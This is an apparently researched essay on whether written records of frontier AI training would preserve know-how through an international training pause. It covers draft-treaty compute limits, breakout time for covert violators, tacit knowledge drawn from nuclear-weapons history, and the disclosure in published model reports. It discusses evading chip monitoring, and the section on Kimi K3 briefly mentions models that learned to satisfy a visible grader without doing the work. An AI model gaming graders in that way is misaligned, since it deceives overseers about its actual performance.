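# How much frontier AI training know-how would survive a pause in written form

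## What a training pause would leave behind

A training pause is an agreed, years-long halt to AI training runs that use more than a set amount of computation. A training run produces a model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude. During the run, software adjusts billions of numbers in the model, called parameters or weights, until the model performs its tasks well. The arithmetic takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months.

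No country has signed an agreement to pause training, though the idea gained much support in 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, and Anthropic called on June 4 for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but such talks do not commit either country to a pause.

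If a training pause took effect and held, the chips could go on serving existing models. The people who trained those models would change careers, retire or fall out of practice, but their papers, code, logs and internal documents would remain. How much skill those records preserve would affect how quickly someone violating the pause could train a prohibited model, and how well everyone else could resume training when the pause ended.

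### Counting chips and counting people

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The paper sets out a pause as a draft treaty, article by article, and foresees a halt that could last decades. It measures the size of a training run by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication inside a chip.

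The draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need advance approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need no permission. Further training of models that predate the treaty is capped separately at 10^23 FLOP, because many of those models are already publicly available and can't be recalled. The ban's threshold is below the compute used to train frontier models at the time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft counts about 30 models above 10^25.

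Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Computation is the available proxy, and inspectors can find it because frontier chips are expensive, only a handful of companies make them, and a large data centre is hard to hide. *Is a pause enforceable* estimates that detection fails below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, measured against the Nvidia chip commonly used as the unit, and warns that active concealment could raise that threshold.

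Ten thousand overlooked chips could do a lot of training. The MIRI draft estimates that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. At that rate per chip, 10,000 H100s would cross the 10^24 FLOP line in a little over a day and finish a run a hundred times larger in about four months. Real runs would take longer because they don't reach peak performance, but the order of magnitude matters for breakout time, which is how long a party that abandons a pause would need to reach a prohibited capability. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They chose monitoring instead so that existing AI services could continue. If the chips remain, much of the breakout time is the time people need to prepare the data, find settings that work and recover from failures.

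Few people know how to train a frontier model. The draft, which also restricts research and its publication, puts the technical staff of top AI companies at about 5,000. The contributor lists for GPT-5, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 add up to 2,708 names, and Scher and colleagues rounded upward to allow for companies, including Anthropic and xAI, that publish no usable list. These lists also credit people for narrow pieces of work, so 5,000 is a poor guide to how many could run the whole process. Scher and colleagues believe that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical. Their support for this is thin, consisting of common opinion in the field and a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget to develop a frontier model. Still, if the critical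 group is anywhere near that small, retirement and career changes could empty it during a long pause.

### What a run involves, and the paper it leaves

A frontier training run starts with data. Engineers collect text, code and images, remove duplicates and junk, decide how much of each kind to include, and split the text into tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. This work leaves behind filtering code, lists of sources and a table of proportions. The dataset may also survive if somebody keeps paying to store it.

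Next, the team runs small-scale trials, because a wrong guess could waste months on a large cluster. It trains many small models, changing one choice at a time, and extrapolates from the results to the full size. The trials settle the architecture, the data mix and settings such as the learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the parameters. They leave configuration files, charts and internal write-ups. Many of these concern failed ideas, which a newcomer would badly want to know about.

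Pretraining is when the model first learns general patterns from a large dataset, before it is adapted to particular tasks. A distributed training framework, software that splits one model across many chips and keeps them in step, has to run for weeks even as hardware fails. Sometimes the loss, the measure of the model's prediction error, suddenly jumps, and engineers must decide whether to wait, skip some data or go back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. The machines produce logs automatically, and some teams also keep a training logbook, a dated record of faults, decisions and restarts.

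The pretrained model then learns from examples of good answers, from rankings of its outputs by people or other models, and from reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever earned a reward, such as code that passed its tests. This stage leaves behind instructions to human raters, collections of tasks and the programs that grade them. Evaluation runs from the early checkpoints until release and leaves test scores and safety findings. The developer publishes some of these in a technical report, its own paper on how the model was built and how well it performs.

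Together, these choices make up the recipe, which is long. The MIRI draft's definition of frontier methods covers architectures, optimisers, tokenisers, data curation, data generation, ways of splitting work across chips, and training algorithms, and it allows for methods that do not exist yet. The written traces fall into four kinds.

| Kind of record | What it typically holds | Who has it when the pause begins |
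|---|---|---|
| Papers and technical reports | Architecture, main settings, test scores | Anyone |
| Logs | Loss curves, faults, restarts, decisions during the run | Mostly the developer |
| Code | Training frameworks, data filters, graders | Partly public, partly the developer |
| Internal documents | Trial write-ups, plans, design notes, message threads | The developer |

Model weights would survive too, but they are a product of the training recipe and reveal only part of it. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find that the techniques behind AI progress are scattered across code, documentation, communications and human expertise. Their concern is theft. Such techniques are harder to guard than weights because they are often compact and easy to pass on, so a conversation or a glimpse of a screen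 can be enough to reveal one.

An idea that can leak in one conversation should also survive a pause in one memo. It is much less clear whether the rest of the craft would survive in writing. Knowing that a technique exists is a small part of keeping a cluster running through a week of problems, and some of that ability may be tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down and perhaps nobody could.

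### The floor

Know-how is the ability to carry out a task successfully, which is different from having a description of it. Know-how falls when practice stops and veterans leave, but the written record may keep it from falling below a certain level. That level, the floor, is what a competent new team could achieve from the surviving record with enough computing power but no access to veterans.

Such a team might eventually equal the best model of 2026 from documents alone, but take three years to do it. A gap in the record limits how capable a model the team can build only if experiments cannot fill it. Most gaps slow the team down instead. On a cluster of 10,000 H100s, a single failed attempt at the four-month run described above could waste months. Breakout time depends on how long the work takes, so it can't be estimated just from evidence that a team "could reproduce" a model.

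The new team could also get help from existing AI models, which the MIRI draft leaves in service. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its internal code, Axios reported. With such a model, the team might be able to use records that a person could not follow alone. This is a reason to expect the team to recover more, at a minimum, than older cases of lost skill would suggest.

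A high floor on surviving know-how is bad news for people who fear breakout, because the departure of veterans then adds little safety, and a government with hidden chips and a good archive stays dangerous however long the pause lasts. It is more welcome to people planning for a lawful restart. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that computing power keeps growing while a lab waits, so the lab resumes with more of it than it had when it stopped and passes the later milestones faster. A team moving that quickly needs to remember which settings made earlier runs fail and which safety tests caught problems.

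If documents preserve little know-how, the first camp faces a less obvious drawback. A party that secretly keeps a team in practice gains a large advantage over everyone who complied, so the temptation to keep one grows. The MIRI draft reduces this problem, perhaps by accident, because it would let people stay in practice legally through approved runs of up to 10^24 FLOP, about a third of DeepSeek-V3's scale. Each run would also add to the record, since the applicant must show the treaty's technical body all its training code and data. People would still fall out of practice with the largest runs and with any methods not on the treaty's list of approved techniques.

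### Breakout time without a term for skill

A proposal published online in September 2026, timed for the summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, would set the limits of a pause directly by breakout time. It is modeled on the former nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep that country at least a year away from a bomb. The pause would permit AI only up to a level that leaves a skilled team with ample resources at least two to three years away from building AI that either improves itself without human help or enables biological attacks. That range includes a safety margin. The author wants the true figure to be at least one year, because institutions react slowly, and would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months.

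Regulators would mainly limit the strength of the best permitted model and the number of chips that any one party may hold. A stronger model with a given number of chips might allow the same breakout time as a weaker model with twice as many. If somebody leaked a more efficient training method, the authority could tighten the limits by ordering the destruction of the strongest permitted model, which would restore the lost time. The author thinks self-improving AI is only one to two years away at the current pace, so meeting the target would already require going back to weaker models. The proposal suggests deleting the weights of GPT-6 and of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

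This scheme accounts for gains in knowledge but not losses. Its definition assumes a team as skilled in the tenth year of a pause as in the first, which amounts to setting the floor at the veterans' own level. That is defensible as a worst case for security planning. But if records preserve much less, the limits would be stricter in later years than the target requires, and some of the deletions might be unnecessary.

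The same omission appears in a formal model. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a follower, six months behind, that secretly advances while the leader stands still:

dB/dt = a · e^(γt) · p(B) + δ · (F − B)

Here B is the follower's capability and F is the leader's frozen capability. The first term is the follower's own research. It starts from a base speed a, rises with the productivity p(B) of the AI the follower already has, and doubles every year as computing power grows. The second term is the diffusion of methods from the leader to the follower, which closes about 10.6 percent of the gap each month. A follower that cheats on the first day catches up in 12 months. One that waits a year needs 8.61 months, and one that waits two years needs 5.74, because computing power has grown in the meantime. The equation does not reduce either term when people leave.

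Multiplying the first term by a factor s roughly accounts for skill, where s equals 1 when the pause begins and never falls below the floor. The catch-up time then stays at 12 months only if s halves every year. Once skill has fallen to the floor, growth in computing power cancels the loss after 12 · log2(1/s) months. That takes about nine months if documents let newcomers work at 60 percent of the veterans' pace, and about 40 months if they work at 10 percent.

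The inputs are illustrative. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months throughout the pause. Tighter control of chip production would lengthen these periods, while a team that regained its skill as it worked would shorten them. Diffusion, which may also depend on records, supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress in the calibration, a share inferred from the model rather than measured. The numbers still give a rough sense of how low the floor on skill would have to be for forgetting to have much effect. Plan A, the proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, has the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. To offset five years of growth at Gan's rate, skill would have to fall to about 3 percent of its starting level.

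## Whether written knowledge can stand without its authors

Skill would fall to 3 percent of its starting level only if almost everything a training team knows left with its members. Michael Polanyi, a chemist working in Britain in the mid-20th century, gave later writers the terms for asking how likely that is. Codified knowledge consists of words, equations, data or code that anyone can copy without its author. Tacit knowledge is unwritten and passes through practice or personal contact.

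Polanyi argued that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, describes the politics behind this claim. Polanyi feared that governments would take over the planning of research. If research skill was too personal for a state to possess, only practising scientists could manage research, so he had a reason to stress how hard that skill is to pass on. He also made a stronger claim, that written knowledge is useful only to readers with the tacit ability to understand and apply it. If so, an archive loses value as those readers disappear, even if every page survives.

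### Copying from paper

In 1974, the sociologist of science Harry Collins published a study of laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary atmospheric pressure. It was his first paper, and in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* he traces his work on the subject back to it. The laboratories had published articles to work from, and some had specific instructions from people who had already built one, but none got a laser working from written sources alone. Those that succeeded did so after visiting a team whose laser worked or talking with one at length. Secrecy explains only part of this. The builders could make the laser fire without knowing exactly which of their habits mattered, so they could not have written complete instructions even if they had wanted to.

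In a later case, some of the crucial details were in print. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes how a Moscow team measured how long a sapphire crystal rings after it is set vibrating. A crystal that rings longer has a higher quality factor, or Q. The team reported values of up to 400 million, and no one in the West came close for about 20 years. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had been stuck at about 50 million.

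The Moscow team's book, available in English from 1985, mentioned that a film of fat on the thread holding the crystal was important, and suggested pork fat. Too much or too little fat spoiled the measurement, and experimenters judged the right amount by eye. The book also had a diagram of a crystal hanging from a very short thread. A reader could easily take the short thread for a simplification in the drawing, but it was a good way to run the experiment.

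Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. They kept failing for months, partly because the sample he left behind was poor. In June 1999, after he returned to work with them for another week, they passed 100 million. Their leader thought they had mainly learned patience. They had been accepting a value after a morning of runs that agreed, while their visitor would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed it. Engineers tuning a model's settings face the same decision about when to stop.

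As an easy remedy, Collins suggests that papers state how hard a result was to get, for instance that the first success took 17 months and 165 attempts and that a practised team now needs about seven. A successor who knew this would neither give up early nor settle for the first plausible number. Scientists leave such details out because publishing conventions make them look like weakness, although they can be put into words. Personal contact was also not always necessary. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported matching the Moscow result independently, using tungsten wire instead of thread.

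### What a training team knows but has not written

Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, sorts tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, according to what keeps it from becoming explicit.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if someone made the effort. Suppose a team drops one source of web text from every training run because it once made a model unstable. Everyone on the team knows why, so nobody records it, and a newcomer working from the files puts the source back. Lacking even a trivial piece of such knowledge can waste a lot of work. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, recounts how Iranian engineers had the information and materials to make centrifuges but kept losing machines because their technicians were skipping a simple precaution during assembly. The engineers found the cause themselves, but one line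 in a manual would have saved them what Carrigan guesses was weeks of work.

Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill that people have but cannot explain, such as balancing on a bicycle. Training a model involves less of it than most crafts do, since the work happens largely on screens. The nearest example may be an engineer's ability to read a loss curve. After watching enough runs, she can recognize a sudden jump that will settle by itself, though she cannot say which features of its shape she is relying on. If thousands of old curves survive with notes on what happened next, a newcomer could learn the same skill from them or train a model to do it.

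Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people draw on it by living there. Collins's examples are the rules of language and the sense of traffic that a cyclist needs after learning to balance. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, explains that Collins places this knowledge in society itself, whose members' brains connect somewhat as neurons do within one brain. People who rate a chatbot's answers use it when they judge a reply condescending. A team thirty years into a pause would still have raters who could do this, although their standards would have shifted. Research communities have a smaller version of this knowledge, such as a shared sense of which oddities in a run deserve a week's investigation or how far to trust a result from a small model. That sense would last only as long as people kept doing the work together.

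A pause would therefore erode some kinds of tacit knowledge faster than others. The relational kind is the easiest to save, by having outsiders follow the instructions before the veterans leave and writing down the answer each time the outsiders get stuck.

### How a weapon might be uninvented

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the Edinburgh sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi ask whether the world could lose a whole technology through lack of practice. They dispute the common belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb, arguing that documents are not enough to build one. If documents were enough, the belief would be sound, because they are too widespread to disappear.

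Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi base their argument on the judgment of weapons designers. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of American weapons laboratories, in research that MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996). The designers used simulation programs of up to a million lines but said that even these left out major pieces of physics. They considered a prediction pretty good if the test came within 25 percent of the predicted explosive yield. To make up for what the programs left out, they relied on a feel for which outputs to trust. One designer had tried to put that feel into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

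This kind of judgment passed from person to person. Novices worked beside senior designers, who criticized their proposals in detail. A recruit with the right background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to complete the training. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s.

If people stopped designing and building nuclear weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, as MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest, the last people with this judgment would die without having taught anyone. Their successors could still make a weapon, but they couldn't just copy it from the drawings and surviving examples. They would have to repeat much of the original trial and error. A halt would therefore "uninvent" the bomb only in the sense that making it again would resemble reinventing it.

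The history of the atomic bomb is a partial test of whether written knowledge is enough. Physicists who knew the theory in 1942 thought the design work would be easy, and the first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Within three years it had a technical staff of about 3,000. The Soviet team then received a detailed description of an American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and, with Stalin's full support, took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the original project. Britain took five, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had access to Los Alamos's documents, but its first two tests failed.

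These cases are suggestive, but each has another possible explanation. The Soviet Union and Britain had to create an industry to produce the nuclear material, which takes years however good the designers are. Livermore was deliberately trying something new. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the record can't show how long the design work takes by itself. The Soviet designers also needed only four years, about as long as the inventors, to reproduce the most advanced weapon in the world from a description, with no American colleague to ask. Reinvention at that speed offers little reassurance to anyone worried about breakout.

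The interviews also have a weakness, because some designers were campaigning against a ban on nuclear tests and had an interest in saying that judgment declines without testing. However, the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons not to overstate their conclusion, and all three apply more strongly to AI. First, later teams know that the task is possible, and a team breaking a training pause would also know roughly how much computing it takes. Second, related work preserves relevant skills, as civilian nuclear power does for weapons and as the smaller runs that the MIRI draft permits would do for AI. Third, a crude product might be enough, and a violator with plenty of chips could tolerate a wasteful recipe that a commercial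 lab would reject.

Their evidence that a halt can make people overconfident is the most worrying for a restart. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons for three years from 1958. Some senior staff left, and designers who were there recalled that those who stayed, especially the young ones, began to believe whatever results their computer programs produced. After testing resumed, a test explosion to study the ageing of weapons showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated the problem. A team that had gone ten years without a large training run could be just as wrong about how much it still knew.

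### A slower programme

Thirty years after that moratorium, Los Alamos began a longer one. *Representing Time* (McNamara, 2002), an ethnographic study of the laboratory, describes a cycle of designing and testing weapons that had turned novices into experts throughout the Cold War. That cycle ended in 1992, when the government cancelled its orders for new weapons and Congress suspended tests. The laboratory still had to certify every year that the existing weapons would work, and it came to rely on simulations, small experiments and archived test data to do so. McNamara found considerable stress among the staff, who had begun to speak of time as a force of ageing and decay. But they still had salaries and a reason to keep the old data usable. AI companies that kept serving and maintaining their existing models through a pause would be in a similar position, and would lose skill more slowly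 than a profession whose members had scattered.

Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, which also means taking apart its materials and institutions and changing what the weapons mean to people.

Dennis, writing in a CIA journal, argues that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. Pakistan, for example, reportedly received the blueprints of a Chinese bomb and enough uranium for two, yet these seem to have done little to speed up its own work. Dennis values the delay because it gives other governments time to act. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that a long reinvention also gives intelligence agencies more chances to notice it.

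Dennis also observes that knowledge does not stay tacit forever. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories with a technician who had "golden hands". Manufacturers later built the skill into a machine, and users now need only learn to operate it. How much tacit knowledge can be replaced in this way is open to dispute. Iraq bought much of the equipment for a nuclear bomb and searched the literature thoroughly, yet it had no weapon by 1991, some 15 years after it started. MacKenzie and Spinardi blame a shortage of skilled people, though an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also cut off what may have been the programme's intended source of plutonium.

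An AI model that has learned to debug training runs holds that skill in a file anyone can copy, even if nobody can put the skill into words. This complicates the assumption, made by writers since Polanyi, that such skills exist only in people and are lost when they die. As long as a pause leaves capable models in service, some of what counts as tacit knowledge today might survive without any human carrying it.

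A violator may also need veterans less than one might expect from how few there are. Carrigan found that countries with successful nuclear programmes almost never recruited foreign weapons experts. These countries sent their own scientists to train abroad, often in civilian laboratories, and then brought them home. Under a pause, a violator could similarly place promising engineers in permitted training projects and wait for them to gain experience.

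### Unwritten by nature or because of the cost

Economists disagree about why people leave knowledge unwritten. Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argued in 2000 that scholars call far too much knowledge tacit. On their account, most of it stays unwritten because writing it down would cost more than anyone expects to gain, so people will write more if the costs fall or the rewards rise. They added that a team sometimes only seems to work without a manual, because its members absorbed one long ago and no longer open it. Critics, including Björn Johnson, Edward Lorenz and Bengt-Åke Lundvall in 2002, replied that a description of a skill cannot replace the skill, and that people must still know how to use whatever is written down.

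*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models an economy using assumptions close to the critics' view. It assumes that people usually need tacit knowledge to interpret codified instructions, and that novices acquire this knowledge only by working alongside an expert. In the model, automating entry-level tasks can slow growth even if it destroys no entry-level jobs, because it moves some novices from the best mentors to worse ones. Since the model assumes that tacit knowledge behaves this way, it is not evidence that the critics are right. But it suggests that the pause itself may not be the only threat, because if AI is already taking over the tasks on which junior engineers learn, fewer people will have the full skill when a pause begins.

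For a government planning a pause, the dispute is about how much paying for documentation would help. If cost is the obstacle, paying departing engineers to spend six months writing would considerably increase the minimum know-how that survives. If the critics are right, it would produce a longer archive that newcomers still struggled to use. The sapphire experiment partly supports each side, since a sentence or two could have told readers how long to keep trying, but nobody could describe the right amount of fat.

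AI is making it easier to write things down. An engineer who delegates a task to a model such as Claude must put at least some of it into words, and the exchange leaves a transcript. But a company that worries about theft has a reason not to write down its best ideas.

### When a floor exists

Two simple models show how much depends on the answer. The numbers in them are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a team has 100 units of know-how when a pause begins. Written knowledge decays continuously at 2 percent a year, as files disappear and formats fall out of use. Tacit knowledge decays at 25 percent a year, as people leave and forget.

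In the additive model documents can replace skill. Written knowledge contributes 60 units and tacit knowledge 40, and after t years the total is

K(t) = 60 · e^(−0.02t) + 40 · e^(−0.25t)

About 52 units remain after 10 years and 33 after 30, by which time practically all of it is written.

In the multiplicative model documents need skill. If W and T are the fractions of written and tacit knowledge that survive, then

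K(t) = 100 · W^0.6 · T^0.4 = 100 · e^(−0.112t)

At the same decay rates, about 33 units remain after 10 years and 3 after 30. The table also includes the case where the archive is perfect and the written part never decays.

| Years since practice stopped | Additive | Additive, perfect archive | Multiplicative | Multiplicative, perfect archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 91 | 89 | 90 |
| 5 | 66 | 71 | 57 | 61 |
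| 10 | 52 | 63 | 33 | 37 |
| 30 | 33 | 60 | 3 | 5 |

Only the additive model with a perfect archive has a floor, at 60 units. With an imperfect archive, the additive total keeps falling, but slowly, and better preservation helps a great deal. In the multiplicative model, preservation hardly helps because it doesn't supply the missing readers. Thirty years of flawless storage raises the result from 3 units to 5.

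Nobody could tell from the first years of a pause which model was correct. Both start with a loss of 11.2 units a year, and after one year they differ by less than a unit. By the time the gap was obvious, many of the people who could have helped close it would be gone.

Reality could also lie between the two. A standard formula in economics covers the whole range:

K = 100 · [0.6 · W^ρ + 0.4 · T^ρ]^(1/ρ)

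The number ρ measures how easily one kind of knowledge can replace the other. At ρ = 1 the formula gives the additive model, and as ρ approaches 0 it gives the multiplicative one. If the archive is perfect but all tacit knowledge is gone, 100 · 0.6^(1/ρ) units remain for any ρ above 0. That is 60 units at ρ = 1, 36 at ρ = 0.5 and 13 at ρ = 0.25. Nothing remains if ρ is zero or below. So as long as ρ is above 0, there is a floor even if documents are a fairly poor substitute for skill, though it may be low.

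None of this allows for relearning, which is what the Soviet designers did. Suppose that after 30 years a new team practises until it has half of the original tacit knowledge. It would then have about 53 units in both models. The multiplicative team starts from 3 units and the additive team from 33, so the difference is mostly that the multiplicative team takes longer and wastes more computing.

Even the loss of skill in the multiplicative model looks small beside the growth in computing power that Gan assumes. Skill would have to halve every year to offset that growth, but in this model it takes more than six years to halve. For skill to fall fast enough, tacit knowledge would have to decay by over 80 percent a year. Forgetting could add much to breakout time only if the pause also held back the supply of chips.

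Which model fits probably varies from one part of the work to another. Nuclear history supports both. Newcomers in the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s designed a bomb from public sources, while the United States later struggled to remake Fogbank, a warhead material, although records of it survived. Training also has working scripts, which bomb-making mostly lacked. A script carries out its own instructions, so it directly replaces skill, and someone who does not understand it can still start it. The additive model describes that situation well until a run fails in a way the script does not handle. After that, the usefulness of the logs and code depends on the skill of the person reading them.

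## What published model reports disclose and what they leave out

A script or log can stand in for a missing expert only if the people who need it can access it. Developers hold most logs and internal documents, so an outside team would have to start from published reports, papers and code.

The broadest audit of what AI companies publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities began in 2023. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people adapt to many uses. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a company either discloses adequately or does not. Thirty-four indicators concern the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern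 its distribution and use. For example, a company can earn one point for naming its five largest sources of public data and another for stating how much water its final training run consumed.

Wan and colleagues asked companies to report on themselves, and seven of the 13 did. The researchers gathered the information for the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, using AI agents to help search.

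The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, close to the first edition's 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page, lists DeepSeek at 32 and Alibaba at 26, although both companies let anyone download their models' weights. xAI and the image company Midjourney came last, with 14 each. The weakest areas included training data, training computation, and how people use the models and to what effect. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model itself, such as its size.

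The fall in the average overstates how much companies withdrew. Wan and colleagues changed the indicators in 2025 and raised the standard for several of them, so a company that published the same information in both years could lose points. Some companies did disclose less, though. AI21 Labs reported the computation behind its flagship model in 2024, about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, but gave no figure in 2025. The index measures only what companies disclose in a given year, but a successor team could use everything they had ever disclosed, including the 2024 figure, which is still on record.

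### Scores and usefulness

Few of the 100 points cover information that would help anyone train a model. The two indicators most relevant to rebuilding one are whether a company describes its data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it and whether it releases code that lets them train the model. None covers learning rates, abandoned experiments or recovery from crashes. Companies also earn points for bug bounties and whistleblower protection, which matter to the public but are unrelated to running a cluster.

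Developers that score low on the index can still publish a lot that other engineers use. Alibaba and DeepSeek were both in the bottom half, but the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi drew on both companies' models for the family of six models it released in November 2026. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the team took the layer dimensions of three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and its first guess at a batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update, from DeepSeek-V3.

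### Three reports compared

A better test is whether a competent reader could repeat each step of training. K2-Horizon is a fully open model family, released with weights, data, code and intermediate checkpoints. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a leading Chinese open-weight model, for which DeepSeek released the trained parameters but not the data. For closed models, the nearest thing to a technical report is usually a system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks. The example here is Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards.

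| Step | K2-Horizon | DeepSeek-V4 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources and mixture | Yes for pretraining; later data needs regenerating | No, only the kinds of text | No |
| Filtering | Yes, with code | No, only the aims | No |
| Settings | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Trials behind the settings | Partly | No | No |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks and graders | Mostly, through released software | Method only | No |
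| Fault handling | Yes, apart from some judgement calls | Partly | No |
| Failed attempts | Some | A few | No |

Anthropic's card runs to 319 pages, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, but its section on training data and process takes up less than a page. Anthropic describes the data as a "proprietary mix" of public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning text that AI models produced. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. A long card like this could help a lawful restart because it records which dangers the developer tested for, but it may not explain the tests fully enough. Wan and colleagues found that companies often give too little detail for outsiders to reproduce their evaluations.

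Three of the open models exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP of training computation. These figures use a common estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. Pretraining the largest K2-Horizon model took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so 23 billion of its 375 billion parameters are active at a time. The family's 32-billion-parameter model took about 4 × 10^24 because it uses all its parameters for every token and was trained on more text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took nearly 10^25. Anyone planning to slightly exceed the limit could therefore download a recipe for a run of the right size, including the pretraining data and the logs.

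### Data, settings and rewards

The K2 Team released 21.6 terabytes of pretraining data, which a successor could download instead of collecting its own. For the later stages, the team points to software that can regenerate the data. If a pipeline relies on another AI model to write text, that model has to survive as well.

DeepSeek trained its model on more than 32 trillion tokens and lists the main ingredients, including mathematics, code, web pages and long documents. It does not name the sources or give their proportions. It explains that it filtered out mass-produced and templated web pages because training on them can degrade a model. A reader could write a filter with that aim but would have to guess how strict to make it, since a stricter filter removes more good text along with the junk.

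DeepSeek discloses much more about its settings, including the number of layers, the size of each sub-network, the peak learning rate, the largest batch size and dozens of other values. A few are vague. For example, the smaller V4 model used ordinary attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others, for its first trillion tokens before switching to a version that needs less compute, but DeepSeek says only that the larger model had "a longer stage" of ordinary attention. DeepSeek also leaves out the experiments that led to its settings, so a reader who wanted to train a model of a different size would not know which values to change.

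The K2 Team explains some of its choices. It first planned to use 67 million tokens per update because DeepSeek-V3 had used 63 million. It then tested scaled-down versions of that batch on three small models and found that halving the batch reduced the final training loss by 2.7 to 5.1 percent. On text the models had not seen, the gain was at most 1.1 percent, and one model did very slightly worse. The team halved the batch for the large run. Readers learn the batch size and a way to choose one, and can see that the evidence was fairly weak.

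The largest gap in the open-weight record may be in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of them. Where no program could check an answer, the model graded the work against a written rubric, and reinforcement learning improved its grading too. DeepSeek does not publish the tasks. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the 2.8-trillion-parameter *Kimi K3* (2026), followed much the same policy. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot explains how its agents searched the web for material and turned it into tasks. It also used a hidden grader to catch models that had learned to satisfy the visible one without doing the work. But it withheld the training datasets. Training and evaluation also used more than 51 million sandboxes (isolated computing environments in which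 the model could act), built from 1.5 million templates, a scale that would be hard to match from a description.

The K2 Team released its reinforcement-learning software and the programs that generate tasks. It trained five specialist models, including one for search and one for scientific reasoning, and merged their weights in a few minutes. A newcomer could at least run this pipeline from end to end, and would learn from it.

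### Faults and failures

Both DeepSeek and the K2 Team had problems with jumps in the loss. DeepSeek found that going back to a checkpoint helped only temporarily. It traced the jumps to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, which the router, the component that chooses sub-networks for each token, seemed to make worse. DeepSeek's two fixes were to let the router choose using a slightly older copy of the model's parameters and to cap certain values inside the network at 10. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why these work. It does not state how old the copy should be or how long to keep using it after a jump, so a reader would have to experiment.

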